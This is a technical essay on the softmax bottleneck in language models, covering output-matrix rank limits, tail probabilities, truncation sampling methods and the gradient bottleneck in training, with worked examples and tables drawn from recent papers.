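A narrow output matrix rules out nearly every complete ranking of the vocabulary. A vocabulary of V tokens has V! possible rankings, but Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) report in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that a matrix with d columns allows at most on the order of V^(2d). For Pythia 70M, with V = 50,304 and d = 512, that limit is roughly 10^4,800 out of 10^215,000 rankings. The permitted rankings are distinctive enough to identify the model. After a single training step on one document, the altered matrix could no longer produce any of the 100 complete rankings that Finlayson and colleagues had taken from the original.

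This limit mostly affects the order of tokens that would almost never come next. The same paper took a ranking from Olmo 3 8B and tested whether the output matrix of its post-trained version could reproduce it. Both models have d = 4,096. The matrix could reproduce the top 2,480 tokens in order, with every other token ranked below them.

If only the most likely token matters, two dimensions are enough to give it any probability between 1/V and 1. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove this in *Lost in Backpropagation* by placing the output embeddings on a circle of radius 1 and pointing the hidden vector towards the chosen token's embedding. When the hidden vector has length zero, every token has probability 1/V. As the vector gets longer, the chosen token's probability rises smoothly towards 1, passing through every value in between.

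The construction is useless in practice. With V = 50,000 evenly spaced embeddings, neighbours are 2π/50,000, or about 0.000126, radians apart. If the hidden vector has length α, the chosen token has a logit of α and each neighbour has α × cos(0.000126), a difference of only about α × 7.9 × 10⁻⁹. Giving the chosen token 50% probability requires α ≈ 10⁸, and giving it 99.9% requires α ≈ 10⁹. Transformers normalise the hidden vector before the last step, which keeps it far shorter than this. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would also fail, because near 10⁹ it can represent only multiples of 64, and the two logits differ by less than 8. The circle also can't produce peaks in separate places, because the highest-ranked tokens are always neighbours on it.

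For k tokens to share the probability equally, d must be at least 2k. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, prove that at this width a single output matrix works for every set of k tokens. Their proof uses a classical shape called a cyclic polytope, which can be illustrated with k = 2 and d = 4. Suppose six tokens are numbered 1 to 6, and token t has the output embedding (t, t², t³, t⁴). The logits are then a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the four entries of the hidden state h. To select tokens 2 and 5, the polynomial must be highest at exactly those two values, as −(t − 2)²(t − 5)² is. Multiplying it out and dropping the constant, which softmax ignores, gives h = (140, −69, 14, −1).

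| Token | −(t − 2)²(t − 5)² | Probability | Probability with h doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.491 | 0.500 |
| 3 | −4 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.491 | 0.500 |
| 6 | −16 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The same matrix works for any of the 15 pairs, each with its own h. For k tokens, the polynomial has k factors, each squared, so its degree is 2k and 2k hidden numbers are enough. Scaling up h brings the distribution as close as we like to an exact split. Unequal shares don't need more hidden numbers. For example, subtracting 0.46 from the first hidden number changes the split between tokens 2 and 5 from 50/50 to about 80/20.

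No output matrix can do better than this for every set. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. At a point where they overlap, a weighted average of the first group's embeddings equals a weighted average of the second's. The same weighted averages of their logits are also equal, so one group's logits cannot all be higher than the other's. When d is even, the smaller group has at most d/2 + 1 members. A model with d = 768 and ideal embeddings can therefore rank any set of 384 tokens above all other tokens, but no embeddings let it do so for every set of 385. With d = 4,096, the limit is 2,048.

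These embeddings are so fragile that changing the last hidden number in the table from −1 to −0.99 would give token 5 more than 99% of the probability. Earlier layers can't compute hidden vectors with perfect accuracy, so Zucchet and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates errors. It uses random embeddings, allows a small KL divergence, and requires d to grow in proportion to k × log(V/k). If the constant were still 2 and the logarithm natural, d = 768 would be enough for only 56 tokens out of a vocabulary of 50,000. With d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the limit would be 346 tokens.

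In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a random output matrix can give the m most likely tokens accurate probabilities for "rather large values of m", and support this with experiments on random and trained matrices. They also derive an upper limit on the number of probabilities that any trained matrix can specify. Based on these results, they doubt that the bottleneck significantly limits what language models can do.

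Random embeddings work because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a hidden vector built from ten embeddings has a high dot product with those ten and a low one with almost all others. For a rough estimate, suppose d = 768, V = 50,000 and every embedding has length 1. Solving ten linear equations gives the shortest h for which all ten chosen tokens have a logit of 15. The other 49,990 tokens then have logits scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.7, and together they get less than 1% of the probability. This h has a length of about 48, compared with hundreds of millions on the circle.

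This method fails when k is so large that the highest of the other logits reaches those of the chosen tokens, which happens near k = d / (1 + 2 ln V). The table compares the three estimates.

| Condition | k for d = 768, V = 50,000 | k for d = 4,096, V = 128,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal embeddings, every set of k tokens | 384 | 2,048 |
| Allowing for errors, if d = 2k ln(V/k) is enough | 56 | 346 |
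| Random embeddings, a typical set, shortest h | about 34 | about 167 |

Results on real rankings fit the lower figures better than the ideal one. Finlayson and colleagues tried to reproduce rankings from Pythia 70M with a random matrix of the same width, d = 512, and failed before reaching the top 100. Their test was stricter in one respect, because it required the top tokens to be in the right order as well as above the rest.

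### How often does text need more?

The estimates concern arbitrary sets of tokens, but the likely continuations of a sentence usually have a lot in common. They may be all names, all numbers or all past-tense verbs. A trained model can place the embeddings of such tokens close together, so that moving h in one direction raises all their logits. It doesn't need to handle a context where the only plausible continuations are "cup", "seventeen" and a closing bracket. Real text is therefore less demanding than the arbitrary sets in the theorems, but nobody has established by how much.

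Entropy roughly indicates how many tokens share the probability. Godey and Artzi measured the next-token entropy of Llama-3.1-8B, which has d = 4,096, on text from the web. A noticeable minority of contexts had an entropy above 5, which corresponds to an effective support size above 148. That is close to the table's figure for random embeddings but far below 2,048, which would require an entropy of 7.6. GPT-2 Small's figure for random embeddings is only 34, which corresponds to an entropy of 3.5, so its matrix may be unable to spread the probability over all the plausible tokens in such contexts unless their embeddings happen to be favorably arranged.

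These are a model's own entropies, and it might spread its probability too widely. For the Pythia models, Izzo gives the true and predicted entropies in some of the worst-fitting frequent contexts. Converted to effective support sizes, three of them are:

| Context | Counts in the corpus | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| A run of tab characters | 420 | 670 |
| "ISI" followed by a blank line | 300 | 690 |
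| "&lt;type&gt;" | 47 | 970 |

Pythia 12B has d = 5,120, so with ideal embeddings it could give equal probability to any set of 2,560 tokens. The first two contexts are well below this limit, but above what random embeddings would allow. After "&lt;type&gt;", the counts are spread over the equivalent of 47 tokens, and the model spreads its prediction about 20 times as widely. A shortage of dimensions is unlikely to be the cause of this wider spread, since even random embeddings of this width could represent a typical set of 47 equally likely tokens.

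The placement of the tokens matters as well as their number, since two badly placed tokens are enough to cause the jester's problem. Chang and McCallum estimated how common this is by training GPT-2 with an output layer that uses several hidden vectors for each prediction. They classed a context as multi-peaked when these vectors were far apart. In GPT-2 Small, 10.0% of contexts in a collection of web pages and 5.9% in Wikipedia were multi-peaked. On the web pages, the new layer reduced the loss about 3 times as much in multi-peaked contexts as in others, and in Wikipedia 4.6 times as much.

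That only partly supports their explanation. Because the other contexts are far more numerous, they account for roughly three quarters of the total improvement, even though the problem of separate peaks should hardly arise in them. The 10% figure also depends as much on the new layer as on the text. A plain mixture of three softmaxes classified only 3.2% of contexts in the same web pages as multi-peaked.

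In models with d of 4,096 or more, the output matrix therefore probably rarely prevents the main candidates from getting the right probabilities. In models as narrow as GPT-2 Small, it could do so in the most open contexts and for some pairs of words. Both judgements apply only to the main candidates, not to the thousands of unlikely tokens whose probabilities the same h also determines.

### Permitted solutions and learned ones

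All these limits assume that the earlier layers can supply whatever hidden vector the output matrix needs, but a trained network may not find it. Godey and Artzi demonstrate this with SpamLang, an artificial language in which each text is one symbol repeated. The right prediction is nearly certain once the first symbol is known, so the circle construction shows that d = 2 is enough for any vocabulary. They trained a transformer with d = 576, which learned to repeat when the vocabulary had 16,384 symbols but did not learn properly with 131,072 at any learning rate they tried. Its output switched between symbols, although each symbol had begun about five training texts and appeared about 300 times.

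Izzo's results on real text also suggest a failure to learn. Among frequent contexts with high entropy, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model did better on longer ones, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between context length and the distance between its predictions and the counts. The output matrix is the same for all contexts, so its width can't by itself explain why the model did worse on short ones. Izzo suggests that a longer input may let the transformer express more distributions, though longer contexts could also differ in what they contain. He also compared models of the same size that started from different random weights and were trained on the data in different orders. At the two largest sizes in this comparison, the models were closer to each other than to the corpus, so most of their error was systematic rather than specific to one training run.

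One source of systematic error is that a model must handle many contexts at once. Zucchet and colleagues studied a case where the hidden vectors are random and fixed, and only the output matrix can adapt. Each context stored in the matrix interferes with the others, and a context with k possible continuations adds interference to k tokens instead of one. The number of contexts the matrix can store is therefore proportional to dV/k. A context with ten equally likely continuations takes up about as much capacity as ten contexts with one continuation each. Real networks can also adapt their hidden vectors, but this simplified model gives one reason why open contexts might fit badly even when d is far above 2k.

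Training can also find good solutions that nobody designed. In one toy experiment, a network with a single hidden layer received a randomly weighted sum of the embeddings of k random tokens, and had to give each token a probability of 1/k regardless of its weight. The network learned a code that closely resembles a Bloom filter, which stores a set compactly by assigning each item a few positions in a row of bits. Adding an item switches on its positions, and an item counts as a member of the set if all its positions are on.

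The toy network's weights fell into two distinct ranges, effectively giving each token a binary code. Its hidden layer evened out the random weights and kept only which positions were on. A token's logit then depended on how many of its own positions were on, so the k chosen tokens nearly tied for the highest logit. Like a Bloom filter, the network never missed a chosen token, but it occasionally included an extra one whose positions all happened to be on. The extra token then received a nearly equal share of the probability. With k = 10, one extra token lowers each correct token's probability from 10% to about 9%, a KL divergence of only 0.095 nats.

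Judging by the standard formula for Bloom filters, such a code would need about 2.08 × k × ln(100V) positions to keep the expected number of extra tokens to 0.01. With one hidden number per position, d = 768 is enough for about 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and d = 4,096 for about 120 from a vocabulary of 128,000. These figures are somewhat below those for random embeddings, but a simple network can learn the code. There is no evidence that language models use it. The toy network's input also identified the k tokens, whereas a language model has to work out from the context which tokens are plausible.

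## Errors on unlikely tokens, and where to cut them off

Even when a model gets its main candidates right, it spreads some probability over tens of thousands of tokens that hardly ever come next. Each gets very little, but the chance of picking one grows with the length of the text. If these tokens together hold 1% of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage sampled from the model has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

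A single unlikely token can ruin the text that follows it. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) show this in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in its training data. They mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution, so that every word had some chance of appearing. Once the model sampled a word with a count of zero, the text turned into nonsense, because the new context had never occurred in the training data.

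Programs that generate text therefore usually discard the least likely tokens at each step and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Epsilon sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability, such as 0.0003, and eta sampling lowers that cut-off when the entropy is high. All these rules also remove some good tokens. In the tea example, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only "cup" and "mug", whose probabilities add up to 0.91, so it always excludes "bowl", which writers use 20% of the time.

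### What the output layer gets right

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) argues that truncation works partly because it removes errors caused by the softmax bottleneck. It detects these errors using the fact that a model with a narrow output layer still gets certain averages right when its loss is as low as possible.

Take one context, hold W fixed, and let wᵢ be the output embedding of token i. The expected loss is

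L(h) = ln Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h) − Σᵢ p_true(i) (wᵢ · h).

The derivative of the first term with respect to h is the average output embedding, weighted by the model's probabilities. The derivative of the second sum is the same average weighted by the true probabilities. At the minimum the two must be equal, so

Wᵀ(p_model − p_true) = 0.

Each column of W assigns one number to every token, and the model gets the average of that number right for all d columns, so its error lies in the null space of Wᵀ, the set of directions that Wᵀ maps to zero. GPT-2 XL has 50,257 tokens and a width of 1,600, so even after requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, the error can lie in a space of at least 48,656 dimensions.

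The model with one hidden number meets this condition at the T-junction. Its embeddings for "left", "straight" and "right" are −1, 0 and 1, and it gives each direction probability 1/3, so the average embedding is 0. The true probabilities are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, which also give an average embedding of 0. The error is (−1/6, 1/3, −1/6), and its dot product with (−1, 0, 1) is zero.

The condition does not require the error to be in the tail, and in this example it falls on a token with a probability of 1/3. In a wide model, however, an error adds least to the loss when it falls in the tail. Doubling a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.00002 raises the loss by about 0.000003 nats, whereas doubling it from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the loss by 0.18 nats.

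### The guarantee for thresholds

Finlayson and colleagues prove that if a model gives every token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability, it gives at most 1 − e^(−δ) to any token whose true probability is zero. The true probabilities of the other tokens sum to 1, so the model gives those tokens at least e^(−δ) in total, which leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ). Keeping only tokens to which the model gives more than this probability therefore removes every impossible token. The bound can't be improved, because the T-junction example reaches it. There the model gives "left" and "right" two thirds of their true probability, and the remaining third all goes to "straight".

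The cut-offs people use are justified only under an unrealistically strict assumption about δ. A cut-off of 0.0009 would require that the model never underestimate any token's probability by more than 0.09% of its true value. If the model gave even one token half its true probability, the guarantee would require a cut-off of 0.5, which leaves at most one token to choose from.

Small cut-offs are more likely to work because the misplaced probability is spread over many tokens. Hewitt and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. If the uniform part has a weight of 5% and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each impossible token gets a probability of about 0.000001, and a cut-off of 0.0003 removes them all.

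### Could this token have probability zero?

A threshold can't keep a good token while discarding a bad one that has a higher probability. Finlayson and colleagues' alternative, basis-aware sampling, uses W to tell them apart. After drawing token i, it looks for a distribution p that satisfies four conditions:

- p(i) = 0
- the probabilities add up to 1
- no p(j) is negative or more than e^δ times p_model(j)
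- Wᵀp = Wᵀp_model

If no such distribution exists, and the assumptions hold, token i must have a true probability above zero, so the program keeps it. If one does exist, the program discards the token and draws again. All four conditions are linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can do the search.

At the T-junction with e^δ = 2, no probability in p may exceed 2/3. In each case only one distribution has the right average:

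| Token drawn | Distribution with zero for that token | Within the limit of 2/3? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | (0, 1, 0) | no | keep |
| straight | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | yes | discard |
| right | (0, 1, 0) | no | keep |

The method finds the impossible direction even though the model gives all three directions the same probability. But the model makes the same prediction at a crossroads, so the method discards "straight" there too, even though it is correct two times in three. The method is guaranteed only to exclude impossible tokens, and it can still discard likely ones.

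For GPT-2 XL, each search has 50,257 unknowns and about 102,000 constraints, and took around a minute with the best commercial solver the researchers tried. They therefore replaced the d columns of W with its 20 most important directions, found by singular value decomposition, which cut the time to about a second. Using fewer columns removes constraints and makes it easier to find a distribution with p(i) = 0, so the approximation can discard extra tokens but never keeps any that the full version would reject. Tokens with a probability above 1 − e^(−δ) need no search, and skipping them reduced the average time to about 0.1 seconds per token.

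### The GPT-2 experiments

Finlayson and colleagues tested the method by having the four sizes of GPT-2 continue 5,000 web page openings. They scored the continuations with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human text. To compare methods fairly, they set each pair to reject the same share of tokens in human writing.

At the settings that suited each ordinary method best, no method won at every size. With stricter cut-offs, the basis-aware version of eta sampling consistently did better than the ordinary one:

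| GPT-2 size | Eta sampling | Basis-aware eta sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Medium | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Large | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| XL | 87.1 | 89.6 |

Human judges saw little difference, preferring the basis-aware text to the ordinary text by 48% to 47% at a strict setting and by 43% to 38% at a looser one.

The method also had mixed results on individual predictions. After "Taylor", it rejected "Sw", which probably got its probability from its similarity to "Swift", and kept the less likely "Hanson". But after "My name is", it kept "Avery" and rejected "Stewart" and "Brock", which were about as likely.

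For GPT-2 XL, scores rose as the researchers added back more of the constraints from W. They take this as direct evidence that the bottleneck causes errors. The result shows that W contains useful information, but W also reflects which tokens resemble each other, and that could help identify mistakes like "Sw" even if the bottleneck didn't cause them.

The derivation also assumes that the network finds the best h in every context. Izzo's freely fitted vectors matched the corpus much more closely than the Pythia models did, so real networks can be far from that optimum. When they are, the equation Wᵀp_true = Wᵀp_model does not hold, and the guarantee no longer applies.

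Basis-aware sampling does not appear in two broad comparisons of truncation rules from 2026, La Rosa's *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* and *The Truncation Blind Spot* by Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues. La Rosa tested 13 open models on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and found that truncation of any kind now matters mainly at high temperatures. He compared the rules on six models whose accuracy was stable, and none improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, which are in the range of typical default settings. At 1.3, six of the 13 models lost 17 to 38 points on the multiple-choice test, mostly because their responses rambled until they reached the length limit or never gave an answer. Truncation recovered nearly all of the loss in the fragile models on which he tried it.

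Temperature has a large effect on the total probability of unlikely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1, each of 50,000 unlikely tokens is a millionth as probable as the top token. Together they hold 4.8% of the probability, which rises to 55% at temperature 1.3 and falls to 0.01% at 0.7.

### Narrow layers, limited data and hedging

Tail errors also arise where the bottleneck can't be the cause. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a GPT-2 Medium on web text and treated its output as a language with known probabilities. They then trained new models on samples from it. A second GPT-2 Medium has the same width as the first, so some setting of its parameters reproduces the language exactly. But the trained model gave too little probability to rare sentences and too much to scrambled ones. More data reduced the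 error at first, but this levelled off before the model had seen 30 million sentences. The wider GPT-2 Large followed the same pattern.

Hewitt and colleagues explain errors on unlikely tokens as hedging. The loss for a token grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero, so a model that can't identify exactly which words are impossible gets the lowest expected loss by giving every word at least a little probability.

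How much probability a model must spread over unlikely tokens depends on how much of the language is rare. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) use a simplified setting in which the r-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α. After m training examples, the items seen exactly once have a total probability proportional to m^(1/α − 1). For computer code, α is about 1.5, so ten times as much data cuts this total by about half. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so more data hardly reduces it.

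The entropy of the text a model writes should equal the model's loss on human text. In tests of base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the entropy was too high, and the gap widened as the text got longer. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the gap by only about 10% for ordinary text and by about half for code, which matches the account based on rare items. Larger models also have wider hidden vectors, so if the bottleneck caused most of the excess, the gap for ordinary text should probably have narrowed more. However, the measure covers whole passages, so it includes errors that build up from step to step as well as errors on unlikely tokens.

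*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) identifies another, smaller source of error, which is numerical differences between the software that trains a model and the software that runs it. Unlikely tokens are especially vulnerable to these differences.

Limited data and hedging therefore probably explain more of the tail error than the rank limit does, although no experiment has measured how much each contributes in a large model. A narrow layer could still contribute by making the model learn to give implausible tokens too much probability. LeBrun and colleagues' experiment can't rule this out, because a student as wide as its teacher can express the teacher's distribution but may still have difficulty learning it.

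### Which probabilities are suspect

Hedging need not harm calibration. A model may not know which rare word will come next, yet know how often some rare word does. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured how much probability several truncation rules discard, and how often the discarded tokens include the one a human writer chose. These are averages over five open models:

| Rule | Probability discarded | Human choices discarded |
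|---|---|---|
| Top 10 tokens | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top 50 tokens | 8% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Epsilon, cut-off 0.0003 | 4% | 4.2% |

The total probability in the tail is about right. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the models are calibrated, since errors in different contexts can cancel. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) reports that errors varied with context in the older OPT models. The models' top-p sets contained the next word less often than p, and the shortfall was largest in the contexts where the models were most certain.

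The probabilities of individual rare tokens are much harder to check. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Full-ECE* that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared in a test set of 5,000 sentences, and another 41% appeared at most ten times. Their measure pools the probabilities of all tokens, not just the top one. But with ten groups of equal width, every probability below 0.1 falls into the same group, so the measure can detect an error in the total of these probabilities but not in how the model divides that total among tokens.

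Most measures of confidence hardly depend on the tail. The usual ECE uses only the top prediction, a multiple-choice test uses a few letters, and stated confidence uses a few number tokens. If the tail holds one percentage point too much probability, a top token that should have 0.80 gets about 0.79. Truncation can distort answer probabilities estimated by sampling more than this, because it can remove an unlikely answer completely.

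Entropy is much more sensitive to errors on unlikely tokens. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.95. If a single alternative has the other 0.05, the entropy is 0.20, but if 50,000 tokens share it equally, the entropy is 0.74. An error in how the model spreads that last 5% can more than triple the entropy without changing the top token's probability.

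## What a narrow output layer does to training

Results from SpamLang and the Pythia models suggest that a network can fail to learn distributions that its output matrix can represent. Two studies from 2026 look for the cause in training. Zucchet and colleagues measured how the error grows with k, the number of plausible next tokens. Godey and Artzi traced the training signal back through the output matrix and argue that most of it is lost there.

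### Why open contexts are harder to learn

Zucchet and colleagues' main finding is that a network learns a context's distribution less well when the context has a larger number of plausible continuations. They call this the "curse of ambiguity". In their theory, they analyze only the output matrix and assume that each context has a random hidden vector of length 1 and k equally likely continuations.

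The number of contexts that W can store is proportional to dV/k, as a short calculation shows. Suppose W is a sum of patterns, one per context, and each pattern raises the logits of its context's k tokens by 1 when multiplied by that context's hidden vector. The dot product of two random unit vectors is small, with variance 1/d, so each pattern also adds a little noise to its tokens' logits in every other context. A given token belongs to a fraction k/V of the patterns. With n contexts, the noise on each logit therefore has a variance of about nk/(dV), and the right tokens keep the highest logits only while this is well below 1.

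Normally trained matrices hold more contexts than this construction, but their capacity follows a similar law. With d and V both 128, a trained matrix ranked the right tokens on top for 1,028 contexts when k was 4 and for 385 when k was 16, a somewhat smaller drop than the fourfold one the formula predicts.

Open contexts also take longer to learn. At first every token has a probability of about 1/V, and training raises a token's logit each time the token appears. If k tokens share the continuations, each appears only one time in k. The gap Δ between the logits of plausible and implausible tokens then obeys

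(k²/V)(e^Δ − 1) + (k(V − k)/V)Δ = t,

where t is the learning rate times the number of times the context has appeared. Early on, Δ is roughly t/k, and the KL divergence falls as ln(V/k) − t/k. Much later the divergence approaches k/t. From then on, doubling the exposure halves the error for any k, but a context with ten continuations still has ten times the error of a context with one.

These formulas assume that training uses the whole distribution at every step, but real text supplies one next token at a time. Each token raises its own logit and lowers the others, so the logits of equally likely tokens never settle at the same value. At a learning rate of 1, this adds (k − 1)/(4k) to the KL divergence, a noise floor that further training doesn't remove. For k = 2, the two logits typically differ by about 1. The model then assigns probabilities of 73% and 27% instead of 50% each, and which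 token gets the higher probability keeps changing.

The floor is proportional to the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the typical split is 52.5% to 47.5%. Training runs usually lower the learning rate towards zero at the end, so the floor matters less than the formula suggests.

The table applies these laws to a vocabulary of 50,000. The last column gives the average number of times a context must appear before each of its continuations has followed it at least once.

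| k | t needed for a KL divergence of 0.1 | Noise floor at learning rate 1 | Appearances needed to see every continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 203 | 0.225 | 29 |
| 100 | 1,794 | 0.248 | 519 |

The last column has nothing to do with neural networks, since someone who estimated the probabilities by counting would also need more examples for an open context. A good estimate made from m examples has a KL divergence from the true distribution that is roughly proportional to k/m. So part of the curse is statistical, and a wider output layer wouldn't remove it.

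### A language built from children's stories

To test whole transformers, Zucchet and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, to make a language with known probabilities. They kept the 2,000 most frequent words and counted which words followed each of about 1.1 million word pairs. They generated new text by drawing each word according to the counts for the two words before it. They trained a transformer with 4 million parameters and d = 256 on about 100 million words of this text.

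Among equally common word pairs, those with a larger effective support size had a higher KL divergence. The model consistently gave too much probability to words that don't follow the pair in the stories, and the entropy of its predictions was too high.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time. For each version, they fitted a line through the contexts where the KL divergence was 0.5 nats. If all of that error came from giving probability to implausible words, those words would have 39% of the total probability. The line shifted evenly when a change helped all contexts and tilted when it mainly helped open ones.

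| Change | Values tried | Contexts that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Wider transformer, output layer still 256 wide | 32 to 1,024 | all, about equally |
| Longer training | 356 to 12,000 steps | all, about equally |
| Larger d, same transformer | 32 to 1,024 | mainly open ones |
| Training on the full distribution for each pair | yes or no | mainly open ones |

The last change gives the model the true probabilities of all 2,000 words at every step, which is possible only because the language is artificial. It shows that learning from single words accounts for some of the error in open contexts, even though the learning rate fell during these runs.

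The result for d partly supports the idea that a narrow output layer hurts open contexts most. The transformer was 256 wide, so an output layer of 512 or 1,024 received no more than 256 independent numbers, and only the values from 32 to 256 test the idea. According to the estimate for random embeddings in the section on shared probability, d = 32 is enough for about 2 equally likely words out of 2,000, and d = 256 for about 16. The narrow versions may have been unable to express the right distributions, however they were trained. In a transformer 32 wide, h also has only 32 independent numbers, yet changing the transformer's width helped or hurt all contexts about equally. That fits poorly with the claim that the width of h matters mainly for open contexts.

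### A small model compared with a larger one

The true distribution of real text is unknown, so Zucchet and colleagues treated a larger model's predictions as the truth. They ran the base models OLMo-2 1B and 13B on about 51 million positions in text from the OLMo training corpus, with the 13B model as the reference. To estimate how common a context was, they counted how many other contexts produced a similar hidden vector in the 13B model.

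The 1B model's predictions differed more from the 13B model's where the 13B model's distribution was more spread out. Within groups of equally common contexts, the correlation between the log of this difference and the log of the spread reached 0.61, and it was weakest at intermediate frequencies. Some rare contexts were an exception, and the two models agreed closely there. In 61% of these, compared with 11% elsewhere, the previous token had appeared earlier in the same text followed by the same next token, so the models could copy it.

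The 13B model is a poor substitute for the true distribution. If both models put the same excess probability on implausible tokens, the KL divergence between them is zero and the comparison misses the error. The 13B model's entropy also doesn't reliably indicate how many continuations are plausible. Izzo's counts for "&lt;type&gt;" were far less spread out than the largest Pythia model's prediction. A context can seem to have many plausible continuations because the larger model learned it badly, and the smaller model may then disagree for the same reason.

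The frequency estimate has a similar weakness. It works for common contexts but is noisy for rare ones. On the artificial language, where the true counts are known, its correlation with them was 0.86 across all positions but only 0.30 when each distinct context counted once.

OLMo-2 7B, which also has a wider hidden vector than the 1B model, was closer to the 13B model overall. The largest gains came in common contexts with few plausible continuations. If the width of h were the main problem, they should have come in contexts with the widest range of plausible continuations. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the larger model could store more contexts.

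### The signal on its way back

A network is trained by computing derivatives backwards from the loss. For one position in a text, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is the model's distribution minus a vector that has a 1 for the token that came next and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying these V numbers by Wᵀ gives the derivative with respect to h, which has only d numbers. The layers below W receive only these d numbers, so any part of the logit gradient in the null space of Wᵀ never reaches them, a limitation called the gradient bottleneck.

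In the tea example from the first section, the toy model has d = 2 and gives "cup" a probability of 0.665, "mug" 0.245 and "bowl" 0.090. Suppose the next word is "mug". The second column of the table shows the direction in logit space that lowers the loss fastest, and the third shows the closest match that any change in h can produce.

| Token | Steepest change in logit | Closest change through h | Lost part |
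|---|---|---|---|
| cup | −0.67 | −0.32 | −0.35 |
| mug | +0.76 | +0.06 | +0.70 |
| bowl | −0.09 | −0.44 | +0.35 |

With these output embeddings, no change in h can raise the logit of "mug" sharply while leaving that of "bowl" almost unchanged, so the best available change mostly lowers the logits of the other two words. The lost part of the gradient is 84% as long as the full gradient, even though only one direction out of three is missing.

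In real models, far more directions are missing. Godey and Artzi measured the lost part of the gradient in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 on web documents, and found that it had 95 to 99% of the full gradient's length. Because the lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, by Pythagoras the surviving part has between 14 and 31% of the original length, not 1 to 5%. This agrees with the cosine similarity they report between the surviving part and the full gradient, which is roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

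A random W would do about as well as the trained one. A random set of d directions out of V keeps d/V of a vector's squared length on average, or 12% of the length for GPT-2 Small and 18% for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Gradient Bottleneck*, Godey and Artzi likewise compare their models' trained matrices to a random projection. A better matrix could keep more, because in Pythia-1B fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions capture 70% of the gradient of a large batch. Training doesn't seem to find such a matrix. In OLMo-2-1B, the share lost stayed nearly constant throughout training, so the loss of signal can't by itself explain why some small models get worse late in training.

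The part of the training signal that gets through the output layer to the earlier layers also mixes up related tokens. In GPT-2, when "Wayne" follows "John", the signal also favours "Rooney", "Bruce" and "Detroit". When the correct token is the month "May", the signal favours other months, but also "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem".

### How much of the lost part is useful?

The length of the gradient is a poor measure of how much the model has left to learn. Suppose the model already gives the true probabilities for the tea sentence, 0.5 for "cup", 0.3 for "mug" and 0.2 for "bowl". When the next word is "mug", the logit gradient is still (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), which has a length of 0.88. The gradient averages to zero over all the words that might follow, so this gradient is entirely sampling noise. In a context with ten equally likely continuations, the noise has a length of 0.95 even when the model's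 probabilities are exactly right. Some of the lost 95 to 99% must be this kind of noise.

The same problem affects another of Godey and Artzi's experiments. They changed the logits of trained models either directly along the gradient or only in ways that a step in h can produce, and found that the direct change lowered the loss far more for the same total change in logits. But they measured the loss on the same 1,024 tokens that supplied the gradient. Raising the logit of the token that came next always lowers the loss on those tokens, even where that token was a matter of chance.

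The lost part of the logit gradient still updates W, which makes the correction that h could not. The gradient for each token's output embedding is that token's entry in the logit gradient multiplied by h. In the tea example, the embedding of "mug" moves by 0.76 times h, that of "cup" by −0.67 times h and that of "bowl" by −0.09 times h, all scaled by the learning rate. For the same h, this changes the logits in the same proportions as the steepest change in the table.

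But one matrix has to serve every context, and corrections for different contexts interfere. Godey and Artzi prove that when W and all the hidden vectors take a small step together, the resulting change in the logit matrix has rank at most 2d. The gradient for a large batch can have a rank close to V, so the step can't follow it exactly. In Pythia-1B, where 2d is 4,096, reproducing 99.9% of the gradient for 500,000 tokens took up to 30,000 directions. An exact match may not be desirable, though, since the gradient includes sampling noise.

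### Narrowing the last step of a 2B model

To measure the effect on training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text. All had the same six-layer transformer with a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and about 2 billion parameters in total. The models differed only in the output matrix, which Godey and Artzi built as a product of two smaller matrices so that they could vary its rank from 32 to 4,096.

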